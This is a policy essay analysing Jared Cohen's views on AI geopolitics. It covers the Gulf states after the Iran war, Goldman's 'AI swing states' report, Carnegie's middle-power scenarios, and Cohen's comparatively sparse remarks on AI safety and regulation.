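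Cohen also saw the rivalry between Washington and Beijing develop less uniformly than he had expected. On *Odd Lots* he had predicted that the relationship would get "worse for longer" after a calm spell. In February 2026, during the week of an AI summit in New Delhi, he wrote in the TIME article *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China* that trade tensions had eased for now while the technology race was accelerating. Both governments had relaxed export controls, the United States on semiconductors and China on rare earths.

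Then the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states. Just after Cohen had spent a week in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates, Mike Gallagher interviewed him at the Hudson Institute. Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, introduced him as "a good friend". Cohen took back part of what he had said in London, saying the war had shown that the region wasn't yet a tale of two parts because the rich Gulf states had been "sucked back" into its conflicts. The Emirates had taken more missiles than the other Gulf states combined.

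He nevertheless remained "very long-term bullish". The Gulf states still held about 40% of the world's $14.2 trillion in sovereign wealth, and he still thought they had several of the main ingredients for AI.

Cohen played down the attacks on data centers. A Shahed, a cheap Iranian drone, might make only a small hole in a building, but Iran would spread the pictures on Telegram until the mainstream press picked them up. He doubted that drones were a top concern for the companies paying for these data centers. But he also said the early attacks had been dangerous, and that when Iran threatened banks and technology companies "you sort of have to take them at their word". An executive deciding whether to build there has to allow for the threat, even if most of the damage so far is to the region's image.

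Cohen's remedies were for oil. The Emirates rely on the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Gulf that Iran had closed, for about half of their trade through the region. He thought new pipelines and a bigger port at Fujairah, outside the strait, could end that reliance in about three years. Saudi Arabia would store ten times as much crude and send more of it to the Red Sea. But pipelines would not protect a data center in Abu Dhabi, which would still be within range of Iranian drones. In 2024, Cohen's worry about the Gulf was whose side its governments would be on in ten years. There was now a physical danger as well, and he offered no plan for dealing with it.

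He expected the war to end in a "sloppy peace" of half-solutions, with Iran keeping one or two thousand ballistic missiles and able to close the strait again whenever it liked. He suspected that Tehran would try to drag things out until after the American midterm elections in November, but GZERO Media reported in mid-June that the two sides had already reached a deal to end the war and reopen the strait. Cohen was closer on the substance, since Bremmer judged that the deal fell far short of resolving the wider conflict. If Iran keeps its missiles, companies will have to consider them each time they decide to build or re-equip a data center in the Gulf. Cohen's forecast is therefore a reason to be less optimistic about the region than he is.

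The war changed what Cohen said about the Gulf's risks more than it changed his preference for building there. The US also kept working with the Gulf, and loosened its chip controls for the Emirates that July.

Cohen gave his clearest statement on the limits of swinging when an audience member asked about China. He expected the Gulf states to sell China more oil, partly by taking Iran's share. Technology was "the one exception", because there "they have to choose sides". He said they had cut ties with Chinese suppliers at Washington's request, but the Biden administration still restricted their access to chips under its Diffusion Rule, a set of limits on advanced chip exports issued in its last days. Cohen had taken this position on technology in 2024 and dropped it on *Odd Lots*. The evidence supports it, since the Gulf states can practice multi-alignment as sellers of oil but not when they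 need to buy advanced chips.

When asked which swing state was most undervalued, Cohen chose South Korea. He cited its technology, its weapons industry and how "difficult" it could be about alignment, and suggested that the United States "hug them a little closer". He had previously favored Australia but thought it now got plenty of attention.

### Goldman's "AI swing states"

In December 2026 Goldman gave Axios exclusive access to a report on countries that could gain power from the AI boom. *Non solo Cina e Usa* (Zapponini, 2026) and *高盛报告：AI繁荣有望催生新型地缘政治权力玩家* (CFi.CN, a Chinese financial site, 2026) both describe the report as the bank's work and name no author, so it can't be attributed to Cohen. It does belong to a line of work that he and Lee began. Lee had already used the phrase "AI swing states" on *Odd Lots* for their December 2023 paper.

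The report sorts the countries into four groups. The last column gives the closest of the criteria that Cohen and Lee used in 2023.

| Group | Countries | What they offer | Closest 2023 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial gatekeepers | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Control of a choke point |
| Capacity builders | The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Australia | Capital, energy and infrastructure | A national strategy and capital |
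| Innovation hubs | Britain, France, Canada, Israel | Research and engineering talent | Distinctive technology and talent |
| Demand creators | India, Brazil, Indonesia | Large markets | Economic or regulatory power |

(The Chinese account leaves Taiwan out of the first group.)

All eight countries from the 2023 list are here, along with eight new ones. The largest change is in the last row. In 2023 Cohen and Lee emphasized regulation and discussed the European Union as a bloc whose rules for 450 million people could shape AI elsewhere. Three years later, Goldman emphasized paying customers instead. This makes sense after so much spending on data centers, which need buyers for what they produce. The change also brings back Brazil and Indonesia, which Cohen had stressed in early 2023 and then left off his AI list.

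Goldman argues that these countries have a short window to turn the world's dependence on them into lasting influence. But in 2023, Cohen and Lee had already described a window of "a few years at most" before countries' strategies hardened. Neither Goldman nor Cohen has said how an outsider could tell that the window had closed.

The report's cautions are more useful. If financing for AI becomes scarce, countries with sovereign wealth will gain bargaining power. If demand falls short, countries that subsidized data centers could be left with idle ones. The capacity builders would suffer most, since a government that has paid for power lines and offered cheap electricity can't recover its money from an idle data center with aging chips. A gatekeeper such as the Netherlands would also lose sales, but its factories could still serve other buyers. The risk directly affects Cohen's hopes for the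 Gulf, whose new standing in AI depends on continued demand for computing power from others.

Goldman also warns that countries with nothing the industry needs may become "AI deserts". High-income countries have 77% of the world's data center capacity, and low-income countries have less than 0.1%. These figures show which countries are being left out, but they are a poor measure of which have leverage. The United States accounts for much of the high-income share, and India, Brazil and Indonesia appear in the report because of their customers.

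Economic leverage may not bring political independence, a further caution that deserves more weight than the report's optimism suggests. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and distinguish between where a company has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Neither having a company's headquarters nor hosting its work is enough to give a government control. Lists of countries like Goldman's or Cohen's make it easy to credit governments with power that belongs to companies, some of them foreign.

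Some countries outside Goldman's four groups are also working with both the United States and China. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes Kazakhstan as benefiting from American and Chinese investment while the two powers build rival AI blocs, but calls its position "very precarious". Kazakhstan's approach is closer to Cohen's original idea than anything the Netherlands or Taiwan has done with advanced chips.

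### Carnegie's scenarios for middle powers

In October 2026, Carnegie researchers published a less hopeful analysis, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), which Winter-Levy wrote with his two co-authors from the Carnegie data center study. The paper starts from two unknowns: how fast the best AI improves, and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four possible worlds, which the paper calls Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

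Goldman's argument matters most in Chokepoint World, the scenario with fast progress and a large gap. One or a few companies build systems that others can't copy. They stop competitors from training models on their outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. As the systems become more useful to hackers and armies, Washington restricts who may use them. A middle power's best option may then be to hold something the United States needs, so that Washington hesitates to cut it off. Winter-Levy finds such choke points valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

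Carnegie and Goldman therefore recommend much the same assets for different reasons. Goldman expects them to bring influence, while in Chokepoint World they may only preserve access. The value of that access depends partly on free models such as DeepSeek's, whose open license Lee singled out on *Odd Lots*. If free models stay close to the best ones, the frontier premium is small and an American cutoff does less harm. If they fall behind, even a country with a strong position in the supply chain could lose a lot from a cutoff.

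Winter-Levy recounts that in June 2026 the US government abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The US government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions.

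The order to Anthropic made no exception for countries with choke points, so Taiwan and the Netherlands were cut off too. They would have had something to bargain with, but the episode was too short to show whether they could have regained access. India, Brazil and Indonesia would be in a weaker position in Chokepoint World, because a government that withholds a model for security reasons has already decided to give up their customers. The Gulf states fall somewhere between, because they could threaten to withhold money and electricity from American AI companies but depend on the United States for chips.

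## What does he say about AI risk and regulation?

In his warnings about AI, Cohen usually says the United States could lose its lead, its suppliers or its partners. He has said far less about harm from AI systems themselves, and his few remarks on regulation are mostly about technology in general.

| Danger | Cohen's concern | When he raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the technological lead | The United States may not get enough infrastructure to stay ahead of China | Mid-2023, November 2024 |
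| Dependence on a rival or doubtful partner | China controls supplies that are hard to replace, and Gulf hosts may change sides | December 2023, November 2024 |
| Supply failure | Tariffs, cut cables or a blockade of Taiwan could interrupt AI's inputs | November 2024, February 2025, April 2026 |
| Cyberattack | Hackers are practicing in Ukraine, and repair crews could plant malware in cables | March 2023, February 2025 |
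| Disinformation | Governments can't tell fact from fiction in wartime footage | December 2023 |
| Misuse of AI | No remark in his interviews with Nathan or on *Odd Lots* | |
| Loss of human control over AI | No direct remark in those interviews; elsewhere, one comment that people don't fully understand generative AI | June 2023 |

Cohen has well-documented worries about losing the lead in AI, relying on doubtful partners and running short of supplies. In December 2023, he said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that Washington might try to move supply chains out of China faster than the economy allowed. He said China could then hold back goods and blame quality checks or recalls. In another Goldman Sachs interview a year later, he worried that new tariffs could accidentally damage the AI supply chain by affecting the minerals used in chip wafers. The only thing he called "existential" in that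 interview was China's need to keep up in AI.

Cohen's warnings about cyberattacks and disinformation have little to do with AI. In March 2023 he described a daily barrage of cyberattacks that hackers could test and refine in a live war, and on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* he talked about cables. His remark about disinformation concerned the war in Gaza, where people posted their own footage, strangers online decided what it showed, and algorithms sent it to viewers whose opinions it would harden. He told Goldman Sachs that intelligence services couldn't keep up and that the footage would radicalize people for years. Recommendation algorithms are a form of AI, so this is the closest he came to describing harm from AI systems that work as designed. He didn't mention fake videos or other generated content.

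*Generative AI & Geopolitics* (2023), from the technology consultancy Metis Strategy's podcast, quotes Cohen as saying that people built generative AI but "don't fully understand" it, and that it is "the greatest experiment in anarchy the world has ever seen". Forbes used the second quote for a headline, which Goldman Sachs includes in its list of the institute's media coverage. But Cohen and Schmidt had opened *The New Digital Age* in 2013 with almost the same description of the internet. The line expresses awe at a technology that nobody runs, and is weak evidence that Cohen fears AI escaping human control.

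No interviewer in those four conversations asked Cohen about misuse or loss of control, so his silence on them isn't evidence that he thinks they're unimportant. The subject came up once, on *Odd Lots*, when Lee raised it after Cohen left "the AI side and the regulatory side" of Europe's problems to him. Cohen didn't get a question about it, because the interview then moved to Trump. Lee said that ChatGPT's release had set off an outcry about safety and existential risk, but that the discussion had become "much more muted" even though the machines were now 100 to 1,000 times more powerful. He added that European business leaders were frustrated because they thought the focus on safety and privacy was holding them back.

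### Why he doubts that governments can agree on rules

Cohen's longest comments on international rules are from his March 2023 interview with Goldman Sachs. He said governments have plenty of established ways to cooperate on defense but haven't worked out how to do so on technology. Technological power doesn't follow geography, and some small countries matter much more than their armies or economies would suggest.

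Many international arrangements bring together countries with the same form of government, but the officials Cohen met wanted a mix of American and Chinese technology. If a country runs American cloud software over a Chinese-built telephone network, rules that democracies write for one another cover only part of that system, and the country may not belong to their group.

Cohen proposed interoperability, which would let different national systems work together without becoming the same. For example, he said two countries with digital currencies could keep different privacy laws, but they would have to agree on what counts as a valid cross-border payment and when it becomes final. He expected democracies to have strong views on the design. He said central banks were mostly looking inward, as governments had early in the pandemic, while engineers built the technology "without borders in mind".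 He thought this tension would play out over five to seven years, and that no one was close to the right plan for managing it.

Interoperability suits payments better than it suits AI safety. Banks have a reason to follow a common standard because their payments won't go through otherwise. An AI developer can skip a safety test and still release its model, which can harm people in other countries who never use it. Cohen wasn't proposing a scheme for AI safety, and turning his idea into one would require another way to make developers comply.

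At a conference session he appears to have gone further and ruled out worldwide AI regulation. *The AI Tipping Point*, a summary by the organizer, Concordia, calls "global multilateral regulation" impossible because national approaches diverge too much and non-state actors are multiplying, and it recommends regional rules instead. Concordia names no speaker. But the summary also describes China as America's third-largest trading partner and most formidable adversary, which is nearly word for word what Cohen told Bloomberg, so the view is probably his. Regional rules fit awkwardly with his theory, in which swing states tend to act alone. He also told Bloomberg that the Gulf states compete with one another.

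He is right that binding worldwide rules are a long way off. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an American official using a 2026 meeting to promote adoption and economic growth, while the European Union warned against a race to the bottom. But "impossible" is too strong for narrower agreements. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that rival governments and their companies are moving toward tests for the same few extreme dangers. Shanghai AI Lab requires such tests before release. Abu Dhabi's G42 examines models more closely as their abilities cross set thresholds, and the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

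In the December 2023 discussion for Goldman Sachs, Bremmer argued that climate talks keep moving forward because everyone agrees on the problem and scientists have measured it. Cohen agreed that governments were working from a largely shared set of facts, and said they should keep investing in those shared facts. AI has only the beginnings of such a shared set of facts. According to Brookings, a 40-member international scientific panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first annual report that summer. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

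Cohen also pointed out that elected leaders gain from promising action on climate change but have little reason to pay for it, because the benefits arrive after they leave office. The same is true of spending to prevent an AI disaster that may be years away.

### What he called urgent in 2024

Cohen began his November 2024 interview with Goldman Sachs by listing some "known unknowns" about AI: whether open or closed models would win, whether the uses would ever justify the spending, and who the winners and losers would be. He found them interesting but said "none of them are urgent". He thought the urgent question was whether the United States could get enough infrastructure built, at home and abroad, to keep its lead.

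Safety was on neither list, so the remark doesn't dismiss it. But the choice between open and closed models is partly about safety, though Cohen presented it as a contest between products. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. There will be more such models the longer governments take to decide on a position.

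### What his hosts promised

Several hosts have advertised Cohen's appearances by mentioning AI's dangers or its regulation. Foreign Policy introduced its April 2025 interview by saying that the AI race made the need for safeguards "ever more pressing". PRIO's announcement of his Oslo talk said that generative AI raised the stakes "for geopolitics and humanity". Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *How AI Is Affecting the World Order* (2023) promised "potential threats" as well as opportunities from his webinar with Dave Ferrucci, who had led IBM's work on Watson. Metis Strategy listed the role of government regulation among its episode's subjects. These descriptions show what the hosts thought would interest an audience, not what Cohen thinks of any particular safeguard.

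Cohen spoke with Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, in April 2024. Prof G Media's description of *Conversation with Jared Cohen* lists the subjects as past presidents, geopolitical trends and the global economy, and doesn't mention AI.

Cohen came closer to stating his own view in the December 2023 discussion. Bremmer told Goldman Sachs that much of the world's security and economy now belonged to a digital order "that we have no institutional architecture for", and Cohen said he would "echo Ian completely". But Bremmer had made several other points in the same answer, and neither man went on to discuss AI regulation.

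### Export controls and safety rules

Cohen discusses export controls, which restrict who gets AI, more than any other government measure. Safety rules instead restrict how developers build AI and how people use it, for example by requiring tests before release. Keeping chips from China doesn't make American models safer, and a rival could still build a dangerous model even if American ones were tested.

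When Cohen mentions rules on AI models, he treats them as a handicap. He told Goldman Sachs in 2024 that China governed its models in an "incredibly restrictive" way, which he saw as an American advantage. On *Odd Lots*, he said European leaders privately thought Washington had a point about regulation, which suggests a similar view. But much of what Beijing restricts is political speech, and the Europeans' complaint wasn't specifically about AI. Someone could agree with Cohen on both points and still want the government to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

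### Does the idea of a race leave out shared dangers?

Bremmer, who has written several pieces with Cohen, puts more weight on the dangers that all countries face. In *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, Bremmer (2026) argues that almost nobody is governing AI, even as it has become one of the most charged issues in American politics. In an earlier essay, GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, he warned that an application built to diagnose diseases might also be able to create one. He thought the real catastrophic threat was people using AI for malicious or unintended purposes, and he wanted governments to prepare for the worst. He said they don't because Washington and Beijing each worry more about the other getting ahead than about the technology itself.

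If Bremmer is right, the idea of a race is a poor guide to policy, because the winner may be no safer than the loser. A disease that someone designed with an American model could spread in the United States as easily as in China. Racing may even make such a disease more likely, because each month a company spends on testing gives its rivals a month to catch up.

Cohen could reply, based on his premises, that whoever leads sets the terms, though he hasn't said so in these interviews. Countries that want advanced AI must get chips and models from someone, and the seller can attach conditions. Washington used chips to get Chinese hardware out of the Gulf, and could presumably demand safety tests in the same way. If China led, Beijing would choose the conditions. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, told the Carnegie Endowment that a major concern is China dominating the world's "AI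 stack", the layers of technology from chips to applications. Lee told Bloomberg that people who rely on a foreign model to understand the world also take in the culture its makers built into it.

The reply is reasonable as far as buyers are concerned, but it does much less to restrain the leader. Washington's lead lets it set terms for others, and fear of losing that lead will make it hesitate to slow down its own companies. The conditions Cohen describes are about loyalty to Washington, not safety. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict.

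Cohen's own forecast that neither side will win the contest is a bigger problem for the reply. If he is right, the United States can't dictate terms to Chinese developers, and a dangerous Chinese model would remain a threat no matter how good American models were. Washington would need some understanding with Beijing about the worst risks. Cohen's idea of interoperability could help here after all, because each government could keep its own rules while accepting the other's test results for a few shared dangers. They could start with the tests that GCSP describes, but each side would first need a way to check that the other had run them honestly.
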